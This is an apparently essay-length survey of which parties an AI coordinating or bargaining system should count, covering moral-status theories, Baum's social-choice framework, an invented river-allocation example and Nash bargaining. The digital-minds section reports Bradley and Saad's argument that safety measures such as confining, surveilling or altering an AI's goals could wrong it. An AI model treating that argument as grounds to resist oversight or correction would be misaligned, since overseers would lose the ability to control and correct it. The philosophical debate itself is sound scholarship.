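# Whose interests an AI coordinator should represent when some of those affected are animals, ecosystems, digital minds or people not yet born

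## The question and the decisions it contains

A coordinating system is an AI system that finds, proposes or carries out a joint decision among several parties. The parties may be neighbours who disagree about noise, or governments negotiating a treaty. Some systems only draft proposals for people to accept or reject, while others finalise the agreement themselves. Either way, someone has to decide whose interests the system counts. An interest is whatever makes a being's life go better or worse for that being, whether or not it can say so.

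A designer can postpone much of the difficulty when the affected parties are adult humans, because they can say what they want and turn down a deal that harms them. Many of the beings a decision affects can do neither. A motorway across a marsh, for example, affects the frogs that live there and the people who will live beside the road in eighty years, but its planners can consult neither group. A silent party is one that a decision affects but that can neither state its interests nor give or refuse consent. Animals and future people are the clearest cases. Ecosystems and digital minds are harder, because philosophers dispute whether an ecosystem has interests and whether any AI system does or will.

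### Agents that bargain and mediators that draft

One kind of coordinating system gives each person an AI agent that bargains for them. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, starts from an idea of the economist Ronald Coase: if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal over the pollution without a regulator. In practice, people find it hard and expensive to find each other, agree terms and enforce them. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, and they are the usual reason governments impose a general rule. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to cut these costs massively. An agent would act on its user's detailed preferences, such as tolerating loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. If the user has a child with asthma, the agent would set a high price for diesel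 trucks to use the street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay the residents this "clean air fee" or take another route. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents would lower their prices. Agents would settle cases like these through prices, but Krier also wants a second mode, for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, in which every person has an equal vote.

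Parts of this already exist on a small scale. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained with one another for a week without human intervention. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial runs, some people had a weaker model as their agent, and they did worse. As a seller, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) imagines assistants competing for the same holiday accommodation, where one gives way in return for payment it can spend on something its user cares about more. A programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA (Obadia, 2026) describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives".

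*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) does not accept that transaction costs are the real obstacle. It considers workers whose AI agents bargain with their employers over automation, and concludes that free negotiation would not solve the problem. In its model, the harm passes from one firm to others, so a bargain within a single firm cannot address it, and each firm gains by breaking any agreement among all of them.

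Who has an agent is a separate question. Krier imagines one for every citizen but doesn't mention agents for animals or the unborn. The essay discusses fisheries and forests as shared resources that communities have managed well, and a parent's agent represents the child with asthma. Parties without an agent can't rely on other people's agents, because an agent that acts for someone "must prioritize that person's interests", as *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) puts it. In a small example from Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a colleague a free day with the employee's dog and added, "She'd love the adventure." That may well have been true, but the only agent to speak for the dog was working for her owner.

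The other kind of system mediates. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group of up to five people writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates, and a ranked-choice voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning statement and the system redrafts it. Across the study's 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the result held in a demographically representative British sample.

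Later work has loosened the requirement that people be present. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and joins deliberations while the user is away. The user can correct anything the agent has written. At the time of the report, the platform held 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The opinions that agents wrote from memory alone resembled each other more than those that followed an interview on the topic (a mean similarity of 0.745 against 0.649), and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the opinions reflected the model's own habits rather than information about the user. The finding raises a concern about using the same method to represent a river's fish, which can't be interviewed or object to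 what an agent writes for them.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that a deliberation can affect far more people than take part in it, and that those left out may bear costs. They suggest that if a machine can combine a thousand opinions as readily as five, organisers can invite many more of the people affected. This helps those who can write an opinion. They also cite Habermas's ideal of full inclusion, under which "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded". Fish cannot make such a contribution, so a forum about a river could meet this standard without considering their interests.

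### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's criticism of the Habermas Machine, which is that a system's optimisation target, training data and method of combining opinions all carry a conception of what deliberation is for. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) had already sorted such choices into three decisions. Standing is who or what belongs to the group, measurement is how to find out what each member values, and aggregation is how to combine the results into one verdict. Baum was writing about AI designed to follow the combined ethical views of society. This includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a superintelligence do what existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. Designers of a bargaining agent or a mediator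 face the same three decisions.

Baum's running example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people inside it. The occupants save time, while everyone else gets the pollution. The design gives standing only to the occupants, possibly without anyone having thought about it. One study that Baum cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the programmers set up the car.

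Even when it is clear whose interests count, they can be hard to measure. If an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her answers about how people ought to drive will go slower, and either could be said to reflect her true view. The same problem appears in data on how people value the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates of the yearly rate at which people discount later gains and losses range from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Baum attributes much of that spread to the method of measurement. A cow or a frog cannot answer a questionnaire, and an observer who watches its behaviour or scans its brain must still guess at what the results mean. People who do not yet exist cannot be watched or scanned at all. Baum suggests that the only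 option for them may be a proxy, an available being who tries to say what the absent one would say.

Combining preferences into one decision can fail even when there are only three voters and their preferences are fully known. If the first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option wins. Including other kinds of beings adds a problem of numbers, because one vote each would give control to bacteria, if bacteria counted, or to whichever AI system had made the most copies of itself.

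Baum argues that a designer cannot avoid deciding who counts by leaving the question to the system. If the system decides by consulting views, it must start with somebody's, and whoever it consults already counts. A procedure for choosing whom to consult raises the same problem, so the designer must eventually make a choice. As an example, Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

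The argument is sound, but it establishes only that a designer cannot avoid picking the first members. A system that begins with living humans alone might widen its membership in time, as male electorates did when they extended the vote to women. But women argued, organised and marched for the vote. Parties that cannot speak for themselves can do none of this, so their admission would depend entirely on how much the existing members cared about them. Baum is not hopeful for the unborn, since people tend to value future generations less than their own. Unless the unborn have standing at the outset, the resulting AI would probably give their interests little consideration.

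Another option is to drop the polling and have the system follow a fixed ethical theory. Baum allows that a designer may do this, but observes that it raises the same questions. If the system is meant to maximise welfare, the designer must still decide whether the total includes the welfare of future people and of AIs.

### Holding a view and having an interest

Baum defines standing as having one's *ethics* included in the process. That suits a study of AI that learns morality from society, but it leaves out most silent parties. A fish has no ethical view about how to divide a river, but it has an interest in the outcome because its life can go worse when the water runs low and warm. Baum writes of inferring "cow or frog ethics" from behaviour, but the realistic task is surely to find out what is good for the cow or the frog.

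Philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent can be held to duties; DeGrazia (2009), in *Just(ice) in Time for Future Generations*, notes that the term is roughly equivalent to one prominent philosophical sense of "person". A moral patient is owed consideration. Infants are patients without being agents, and perhaps animals are too. Silent parties have moral standing, in the sense that matters here, if their interests count for their own sake and not only because someone else cares about them. A system that collects ethical views can include only agents, while one that counts interests can include any patient whose interests someone can estimate.

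An entity might also have views but no interests. A language model will produce an ethical view on request, but whether it has any interests is disputed. Baum says that a system based on views might include AIs because they can form ethical views, whereas a utilitarian one would include them only if they can feel pleasure and pain.

Counting interests lacks the advantages that made collecting views attractive, which were that people would have a say in decisions that affect them and the designer would not impose an answer. A fish whose interests are counted still has no say, because somebody else has decided what is good for it and it cannot correct them.

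### The river case

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI system must choose whether people may draw a high, medium or low amount of water from a river. The table shows how each option would change each party's welfare compared with the present arrangement. Parties that gain cannot compensate those that lose.

| Party | High draw | Medium draw | Low draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | +12 | +6 | +1 |
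| Town | +4 | +5 | +5 |
| Residents 75 years from now | −8 | −1 | +2 |
| Fish, before weighting | −40 | −8 | +2 |

If the system adds up the gains of only the farmers and the town, the two parties that could send an agent or write an opinion, high draw scores 16, medium 11 and low 6, so the farmers get their water. If it also counts the future residents at full weight, the totals become 8, 10 and 8, and medium draw wins. The river and the rule of addition are the same in both calculations, so the result changes only because the future residents have been given standing.

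The other two decisions can also change the result. Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried several aggregation rules, from one that weighs everyone equally to one that counts only the most dissatisfied participant. The second kind of rule, applied to the river, picks the option whose worst-off party does best. With only the farmers and the town included, it chooses medium draw, where the smaller gain is 5. With the future residents included, it chooses low draw, the only option under which none of the three loses. Measurement matters too. Nobody can ask the future residents how much medium draw would harm them, so the −1 in the table could only be an estimate. If the true figure were −4, the sum for medium draw would fall to 7, below both of the others.

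All of these totals still leave out the fish. Their −40 is measured on a scale of fish welfare, and adding it to a farmer's +12 would require a conversion rate between the two, as well as a reason to think that fish count at all.

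## Theories of who counts morally

Philosophers have offered several reasons to count beings such as the fish in the river case. Some of these reasons also apply to the water weed, and others apply to the river itself. Immanuel Kant would have counted only the people.

### The capacity to feel

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, made it the test of moral concern in 1789. In a passage reprinted in Animal Rights Library's *A Utilitarian View*, he considers whether reason or speech could separate humans from other animals. He argues that a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old baby, and that even if it had less, the question that matters is "Can they suffer?"

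Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) turned this into an argument about equality. Bonnie Steinbock, who disagrees with Singer, sets out his reasoning in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*. People are not equally intelligent, so if they all deserve equal consideration, intelligence can't be the reason. But they can all suffer and enjoy life. Animals can too, so anyone who accepts this basis for human equality must give animals equal consideration. Singer doesn't mean equal treatment: a pig has no use for a vote, but its pain counts as much as a similar pain in a person. A being that feels nothing has no welfare to count, so Singer calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern", in a passage quoted in the *Study Guide* to his book.

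The theory clearly covers farm mammals. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, thinks jellyfish and sponges may well feel nothing, and describes an ongoing debate about fish, molluscs and arthropods (such as insects and crabs). So the fish in the river case count morally under this theory only if they can feel.

Many people find the sentience theory too generous to animals because they believe that a baby with a fatal illness has a stronger claim to protection than a dog with similar mental abilities. Defenders of the theory can explain why killing a person is usually worse than killing a bird, since the person loses more. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out, the dying baby and the dog have similar interests at stake, so this explanation can't show why the baby's claim would be stronger. Many defenders accept the result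 and say that common opinion is wrong. The objection concerns how much the dog should count compared with the baby, and gives no reason to exclude the dog.

### Subjects of a life

Tom Regan thought that utilitarians had included animals for the wrong reason, and he wanted a theory that protects individuals themselves. If only the total of pleasure and pain matters, individuals are like cups, valuable for what they contain, and it is fine to take pleasure from one if that gives more to others.

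Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) gives moral standing to any "subject-of-a-life", a being with beliefs, desires, memory, emotions and some sense of its own future, whose life can go well or badly for it regardless of its use to others. Regan argues that all such beings have equal inherent value, so nobody may treat one merely as a resource. His best argument is that being the subject of a life best explains why people think it wrong to kill one patient to save five with the organs, even if the patient is not very bright and contributes little to society. Normal mammals over a year old clearly qualify. Regan treats the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a newborn or a fish that fails it might still have a claim on some other ground.

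Critics press Regan on his own example of an overcrowded lifeboat. Four humans and a dog are aboard, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Regan says it should be the dog, and that the answer would be the same if saving the humans meant sacrificing a million dogs. This seems to conflict with his view that dogs and humans have equal value. He replies that equal value means an equal right to respect, and that death harms the dog less because it closes off fewer possible satisfactions. The number of dogs doesn't change the answer because Regan won't add up losses across individuals. His position is consistent, but a coordinating system that followed it could not choose a river policy by comparing total losses.

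### Rational agency

Kant set a much higher bar for moral standing, which he thought belongs to beings that can step back from an impulse, ask whether they have good reason to act on it, and govern themselves by the answer. He argued that moral laws bind people because rational beings make those laws for themselves and one another, much as citizens do in a democracy. A dog has no part in making them, so Kant concluded that nobody owes the dog anything. Birch notes that this view is not biased towards humans as such, because any rational being would qualify.

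Kant still condemned cruelty to animals, because he believed it weakens the sympathy people need in dealing with each other and so violates a duty the cruel person owes to himself. Birch calls this view "abominable" because it makes the duty depend on a fact about human psychology. On Kant's view, someone who had no sympathy to lose could torture a dog and do nothing wrong.

Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, argues that Kant drew the wrong conclusion from his own premises, because a law can protect those who had no part in making it. If only men can vote and they pass a law that guarantees free speech to everyone, a woman has a claim under that law against a man who tries to silence her. Rational beings could likewise make moral laws that protect animals, and Korsgaard thinks they are committed to doing so. She distinguishes animals from machines and plants. Rust is bad for a car only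 because the car then fails its owner. Drought is bad for a plant because the plant has needs of its own, but the plant does not experience the harm. An animal feels what is good or bad for it and acts accordingly, so in Korsgaard's phrase it "matters to itself". Humans are animals in this respect, and when they treat their own food, play and freedom from pain as worth pursuing, they endorse the good of a creature of this kind.

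Korsgaard developed the argument in a book of 2018, and Birch reconstructs that version in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A person cannot rationally decide to pursue something without already taking it to be good.
2. To do that, people must assume that satisfying their natural inclinations is good, and these are inclinations that they have as sentient beings.
3. A being whose natural inclinations are good to satisfy has fundamental value.
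4. Nobody can claim this value for themselves as a sentient being and deny it to other sentient beings.
5. So anyone who acts rationally must treat all sentient beings as having fundamental value.

Birch doubts the second step. He agrees that people can value themselves as sentient beings, and that many do, but the argument works only if they must. A strict Kantian could say that food and freedom from pain are good because they keep a rational being able to function. That doesn't explain why sex for pleasure would be good, but Kant didn't think it was, and he could still act rationally.

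In a footnote to the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard had already suggested a better answer than a list of pleasures. If you were about to lose your reason forever and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, could you honestly say that it would not matter? This does not prove that someone who said yes would be irrational, so Birch's logical point stands. But almost everyone would object to the torture, and anyone who does values their freedom from pain apart from their reason, which is enough for the rest of the argument to apply to them.

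Korsgaard includes the same beings as Singer but counts them differently. *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) holds that everything good must be good for someone, and that goods therefore cannot be added up across creatures. She could give the fish full standing and still reject every total in the river case.

### The argument from species overlap

Bentham's comparison of the horse with the baby has a more general form, which philosophers call the argument from species overlap or from marginal cases:

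1. If all humans have moral standing and no animals do, then some trait that all humans have and all animals lack must explain the difference.
2. No mental capacity can do this. Those that all animals lack, such as the ability to follow moral principles, some humans lack too, including infants and people with severe brain damage.
3. All humans do belong to the human species, but membership of a biological group cannot by itself ground standing.
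4. So no trait explains why all humans would have standing and no animals would.
5. All humans have standing.
6. Therefore some animals have standing.

The third premise relies on a comparison with racism and sexism. *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* recounts that Singer calls an appeal to species alone "speciesism" and considers it morally equivalent to them. Critics could also avoid the conclusion by rejecting the fifth premise, that all humans count, but few are willing to. Most object to how the argument treats infants and disabled people, or to its demand for a trait that determines who counts.

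Some critics say that an individual's standing comes from its kind. Humans are the kind of being that reasons, and a human who cannot reason is still human, just as a broken chair is still a chair. Korsgaard accepts part of this. She says that an infant is a human at an early stage of life, that someone with dementia is a being who should be able to reason but can't, and that neither is a separate kind of creature with the mind of a cow. Jeff McMahan tests the idea with imaginary "Superchimps", whose mental abilities scientists have enhanced. If Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimps, reasoning would become normal for the species. On the critics' view, the ordinary chimps would then rise in standing although nothing about them had changed.

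The appeal to kind may explain why a baby has standing. But even if McMahan's example has an answer, the appeal would exclude the cow only if belonging to a rational kind were the *only* way to have standing. Korsgaard regards infants as rational beings and also includes animals, on the separate ground that animals matter to themselves.

Bernard Williams defended the appeal to humanity in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans matter more or less than anything else, and that people value things from a human point of view because it is the only one they have. He also denied that loyalty to humans works like racism. Racists usually feel they must justify their preference with false claims about the other group's intelligence or character, whereas people offer and accept "he's a human being" as a reason without further support. In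 his most famous example, wise and well-meaning aliens take over the Earth and conclude that it would be better without humans. Williams thought that a person who weighed the aliens' case impartially would have missed the point, which is whose side that person is on.

Singer replied that a racist can also ask people whose side they are on. Williams's example shows at most that humans may defend themselves, not that they may ignore everyone else. Williams didn't think they may, since he regarded concern about cruelty to animals as part of the human point of view. Like Williams, Korsgaard denies that the universe ranks creatures, because she thinks whatever is important must be important to someone. But she draws the opposite conclusion, that if no neutral standpoint puts humans above fish, there is no basis for saying that what is good for humans matters more.

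Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that her daughter has full moral standing because she is someone's child, not because of any trait she has. In Kittay's view, every human being is "some mother's child", and treating anyone as worthless insults the care that raised them. This fits how families think better than any list of capacities does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that relationships give reasons only to those who stand in them, while moral standing is supposed to give everyone a reason. A parent has special reasons to protect a child, and perhaps all humans have reasons to protect one another's children, but a visiting Martian would have none.

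A coordinating system is in much the same position as the Martian. It is nobody's parent or neighbour, so it would have to take its reasons from the relationships of the people it serves, and a being whom none of those people cared about would be left out. Kittay's point may well give human children a claim that calves lack, but it also leaves open whether calves have a claim of another sort.

The argument therefore holds against all three replies if its conclusion is only that some animals have standing. It doesn't establish which ones do, or that they count equally with humans.

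### Being alive

Kenneth Goodpaster's 1978 article "On Being Morally Considerable" asked why only beings that can feel should count morally. Pain evolved because it helps animals avoid what would injure or kill them. If sentience is a means of staying alive, he argued, it is strange to treat sentience as what matters and life as irrelevant. A tree, for example, needs water and light, and someone can deprive it of them.

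Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) gives the fullest version of biocentrism, the view that all living things count morally. Taylor calls each organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its growth, repair and reproduction are directed towards its own survival and the continuation of its kind. It therefore has a good of its own, and Taylor thinks this gives all organisms equal inherent worth. His theory includes insects, water weed and, on a literal reading, bacteria.

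Whether a tree can have interests in the relevant sense depends on what it means for something to be bad *for* the tree. Drought makes a tree's life go worse, but it is harder to say whether it makes things worse for the tree. *Moral Status* explains that cars and paintings have no standing because they have no interests. Singer would say the same of the tree, since nothing matters to it. Korsgaard, whose theory stops at animals, admits "at the risk of being thought a complete lunatic" that she is tempted to go further. It seems to her that a drooping plant gives people a reason to water it, and she even wonders about duties to machines.

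Daily life is the greatest problem for Taylor's theory, because humans kill other organisms whenever they eat. One of his rules for these conflicts is that trivial human interests, such as a taste for carved ivory, must give way to an animal's or a plant's basic interest in staying alive. When basic interests conflict, humans need not starve themselves, but they must share the Earth fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such rules need a justification that doesn't appeal to differences in moral standing, because Taylor denies that there are any. He can partly provide one, since a rule that puts survival before decoration applies to every species. But he also thinks that killing a plant for food is less wrong than making an animal suffer for it, and he has to appeal to sentience to explain why. Once sentience decides between otherwise equal claims, most practical decisions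 will depend on it.

### Ecological wholes

All of these theories assess individuals, and the American ecologist Aldo Leopold thought they left something out. His "land ethic", published in 1949, judges actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community, which includes soils and waters as well as plants and animals. As a young man, Leopold shot wolves because he believed that fewer wolves would mean more deer. He later saw that where mountains lost their wolves, the deer multiplied, stripped the vegetation and starved. Someone who looked only at individual deer would have noticed the problem too late. Leopold argued that ethics had already expanded from the family to the wider society, and that the land was the next step.

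J. Baird Callicott developed this into a philosophical theory in a 1980 article. He made the good of the community the final standard, so an individual's worth depended on its contribution to the community. He accepted some startling consequences, suggesting that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for the difference in size. Cows and sheep also ranked low, because Callicott saw them as products of human breeding that often damage the land.

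Regan called the land ethic "environmental fascism". If the community is all that matters, he argued, and a rare wildflower contributes more to it than one of several billion humans, then someone who must kill one or the other does no wrong by killing the human. Callicott came to agree that the early theory was too harsh. He later argued that people belong to several communities at once, including families and nations, and that duties to the land add to the older duties without cancelling them. This answers Regan, since the closer duties normally come first. But the land ethic can then no longer settle a conflict by itself. When farmers want water that a river needs, Callicott must also say which community's claim is stronger.

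Philosophers also disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for an ecosystem itself. When a river silts up over centuries and turns into marsh, it is hard to say whether the river has been harmed or one ecosystem has replaced another. Lawrence Johnson and others argue that species and ecosystems have an interest in fulfilling their nature. Korsgaard thinks that people who speak of what is good for a species are confusing the species with its members. In her view, nobody has a reason to preserve a species as such, but people do have reason to preserve the communities on which individual animals depend. This reasoning would also support preserving Leopold's mountain, for the sake of the deer.

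### Relationships

The philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel question whether theories should start with what a being is like and then work out how people should treat it, as most of these do. In practice, the treatment often comes first. A family that names a piglet and gives it a bed in the kitchen will be horrified at the idea of eating it, yet may eat bacon from equally intelligent pigs. Coeckelbergh argues that moral standing grows out of shared practices like these. Gunkel adds that people can't look inside another mind to check for the required property, so a theory that depends on this check can't guide them.

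The theory that moral standing grows from social practice can admit almost anything people live with, including pets, heirlooms and a river that a community regards as an ancestor, but it has more trouble with those a community shuts out. A slave in a society that treats slaves as tools seems to have no standing there. Defenders reply that people can criticise bad relationships, and that tests based on properties have an ugly history too, since those in power picked the property. This is true, but anyone who says slaves lack reason or feeling has made a factual mistake, and the slaves can prove it. If standing depends on practice alone, it is harder to say what the slave-owner has got wrong.

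### Digital minds

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) distinguish two kinds of AI system that might count morally. One is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain. The other is a more capable, more independent successor to current language models.

An emulation of a human brain has the better case for counting morally. Bradley and Saad imagine one called Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusts until she thinks coherently. If humans feel pain because of how their brains work, and Emma works in the same way, the main remaining difference is what she is made of. Bentham would presumably have thought that as irrelevant as the number of a creature's legs. Sceptics reply that a simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, so a simulation of a brain need not feel anything.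 Who is right depends on whether experience comes from a pattern of activity or from something specific to living tissue, and no experiment has settled this. The question is not yet urgent, because researchers have only recently begun to simulate the 302 neurons of a nematode worm, and still do so imperfectly.

Language models already exist, but it is harder to tell whether they feel anything than it is with animals. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) observes that people infer what animals feel from shared ancestry and similar nervous systems, and that neither basis applies to an AI. What a model says about itself is weak evidence, because it learned from text in which humans describe their feelings. The paper cites a 2023 study by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who checked AI systems for features that leading theories of consciousness treat as important. They found that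 no system at the time met the criteria, but that future ones plausibly could. Because the theories disagree, it would still be uncertain whether a system that met one theory's criteria was conscious.

Feeling may not be the only basis for moral standing. For Kant, it depends on the capacity to govern oneself by reason, so a system that could examine its own principles and reject them would have a claim to full standing in his theory even if it felt nothing. It is also disputed whether any AI does this or only produces text like that of people who do.

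Parisa Moosavi argues that machine learning brings AI no closer to having "a good of its own". Korsgaard makes the same point about a car, which exists to serve its driver. But something designed for a purpose can still have a good of its own. Farmers have bred dairy cows to produce milk, and a cow's welfare is still her own. The test is whether anything goes well or badly for the system itself. For an organism to count morally, Taylor required only that it have its own good. He thought engineers might one day build machines that met this condition, and he advised readers to keep an open mind.

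Relational theorists don't want to wait until we know whether AI systems are conscious. Pasandi and Pasandi propose graduated levels of consideration based on how people and AI systems interact, together with "relational impact assessments", without claiming that present systems are conscious. They discuss Replika, an AI companion app, and cite a Harvard Business School study which found that users' mental health suffered when the company changed the companions' personalities. That is a good reason to regulate such companies, but the harm was to the users, and it doesn't show that the companions had any moral claim of their own.

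Pasandi and Pasandi also support their approach with an experiment by Ali Ladak and colleagues. Its 1,163 participants gave more moral consideration to AI systems that had a body, behaved helpfully, made their own decisions and expressed emotion. The result could equally count against the approach, because a company can add emotional expression to a product. If such cues gave AI systems a share in collective decisions, companies could add participants to those decisions by building products that display the cues.

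Bradley and Saad do not require proof either, but they use a different test. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible chance that it has interests. How to act on that chance is a later question. If Emma passes the test, they argue, many AI safety measures could wrong her, including confining her, surveilling her and altering her goals. They conclude that developers should delay building such systems until these problems are resolved.

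### The theories compared

In the table, "yes" means the theory gives the party moral standing. "Disputed" means that the theory's supporters disagree, or that the answer depends on facts nobody has established.

| Theory | Farm animals | Insects | A river | Future people | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Bentham, Singer) | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Subject of a life (Regan) | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |
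| Rational agency (Kant) | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Korsgaard's revision of Kant | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Being alive (Goodpaster, Taylor) | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Ecological whole (Leopold, Callicott) | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Relationships (Coeckelbergh, Gunkel) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Future people get a "yes" where they will meet the criterion once they are alive. Whether people who might never exist have claims is a separate question. Every entry in the last row is the same because we can't apply a relational theory to a being until someone describes how people live with it.

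On Kant's theory, only the people in the river case count, so medium draw is still the best option if the system adds up gains and losses. Singer and Korsgaard would also count the fish if fish can feel, and Regan would if they have enough of a mental life. Taylor would count them regardless, along with every plant and insect in the water. None of these last four gives the river a claim of its own, though all have reason to protect it as the fish's habitat.

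Leopold and the early Callicott do give the river itself a claim, and so would Johnson. A relational theorist might too, if the people of the valley treat it as more than a water supply. The case has no row for the river, and the row for the fish can't substitute for one. Suppose the fish are trout that were introduced by anglers a century ago and have driven out the native species. They would suffer just as much from a high draw, so Singer and Korsgaard would have the same reasons to protect them, but a follower of Leopold might want them removed.

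## Why contracts and bargains leave some parties out

A designer who doesn't want to choose between theories of moral standing might hope to rely on agreement instead. If a coordinating system carries out only the deals that every party accepts, each party can protect its own interests. Levine, Franklin and colleagues recommend something close to this for AI systems in general in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025). They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested agents freely join because each expects to do better than under its best alternative. They favor the approach because it stops one party from imposing its view on the rest.

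Bargains leave out fish and other animals because the other parties have nothing to gain from a deal with them. The animals' inability to accept a deal is not the obstacle, since an AI system can often work out what an absent party would agree to. Levine and colleagues tested language models on cases such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. By the researchers' own answer key, models told to follow rules often got these cases wrong, while models told to simulate a negotiation between the affected parties got nearly all of them right. Philosophers also rely on imagined consent. Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, points out that the modern social contract is purely hypothetical, so an inability to consent expressly can't be the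 reason for excluding animals.

### Morality as mutual advantage

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by agreement* (1986), tried to derive morality from self-interest. He began with agents who, in Moore's description (*Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*), seek as much as they can of what they value and are indifferent to one another's interests. When all such agents pursue their own gain directly, they often end up worse off than they need to be. If every farmer pumps as much groundwater as possible, for example, the wells run dry. A rational farmer would therefore accept a limit on pumping, as long as the others do too. For Gauthier, moral rules are limits of this kind, and people have reason to keep them because cooperation leaves everyone better off.

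Gauthier's theory gives a farmer no reason to show restraint towards fish, because fish cannot show restraint in return. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities therefore fall outside the morality he had derived.

To bargain, a party must be able to withhold something others want until they offer better terms. Cows and bees cannot do this, so bargains leave them out even though they are useful. A farmer can get milk from cows and pollination from bees without the animals' agreement.

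Gauthier argued that cooperation can extend to future people because generations overlap, so everyone deals with people both older and younger than themselves. Today's farmers will depend on today's children when they are old, those children will depend on people who are not yet born, and so on indefinitely. But a harm can skip generations. If heavy pumping does no damage for 75 years, the people who live in the meantime lose nothing by it and have no self-interested reason to object. By the time it harms anyone, the farmers will be dead, so no one can refuse to cooperate with them over it.

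Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, thinks that contract theories like Gauthier's are more inclusive than Gauthier sometimes suggested. Cohen argues that they can give many animals enough standing to require "decent treatment", though some beings may have more standing than others. The easiest way to reach this result is to let the contracting parties care about animals, but the animals' protection would then depend on how much those parties care.

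### The Nash bargaining solution

Economists have proposed exact rules for what rational bargainers should agree on, and the best known is the one that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no deal. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes this as the point at which each individual resorts to an outside option. Nash's rule subtracts each party's disagreement payoff from what that party would get under a proposed agreement, then multiplies the gains together. If u is a party's welfare under option x and d is its welfare without a deal, the rule chooses the x that maximises

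(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

and considers only options under which everyone gains. Multiplication favours balanced gains: 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while 9 and 1 give only 9. Levine and colleagues offer this product, taken over all the "affected agents", as one way to define the ideal that an aligned AI should approximate.

In the river case, the disagreement point is the present arrangement, so the figures given earlier are already gains and losses relative to it.

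| Parties with a seat | High draw | Medium draw | Low draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers and town | 12 × 4 = 48 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| The same, plus future residents | No deal | No deal | 1 × 5 × 2 = 10 |
| The same, plus future residents and fish | No deal | No deal | 1 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |

If only the farmers and the town have seats, high draw wins easily. A proxy for the future residents would refuse both high and medium draw, because either would leave them worse off than the present arrangement would. The remaining option, low draw, is the only one that benefits everyone, and a proxy for the fish would accept it too.

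Nash's rule protects the future residents better than addition does. For the same three parties, addition selected medium draw because the others' combined gain of 11 outweighed the future residents' loss of 1. Under Nash's rule, that loss alone blocks the deal. Someone who favours addition could fairly object that the farmers give up most of their gain to spare the future residents a very small loss.

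The formula should be applied only to options under which everyone gains, but a programmer could easily overlook this restriction. Without it, and with all four parties included, the product for high draw is 12 × 4 × (−8) × (−40) = 15,360, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The system would choose high draw because it harms both the fish and the future residents.

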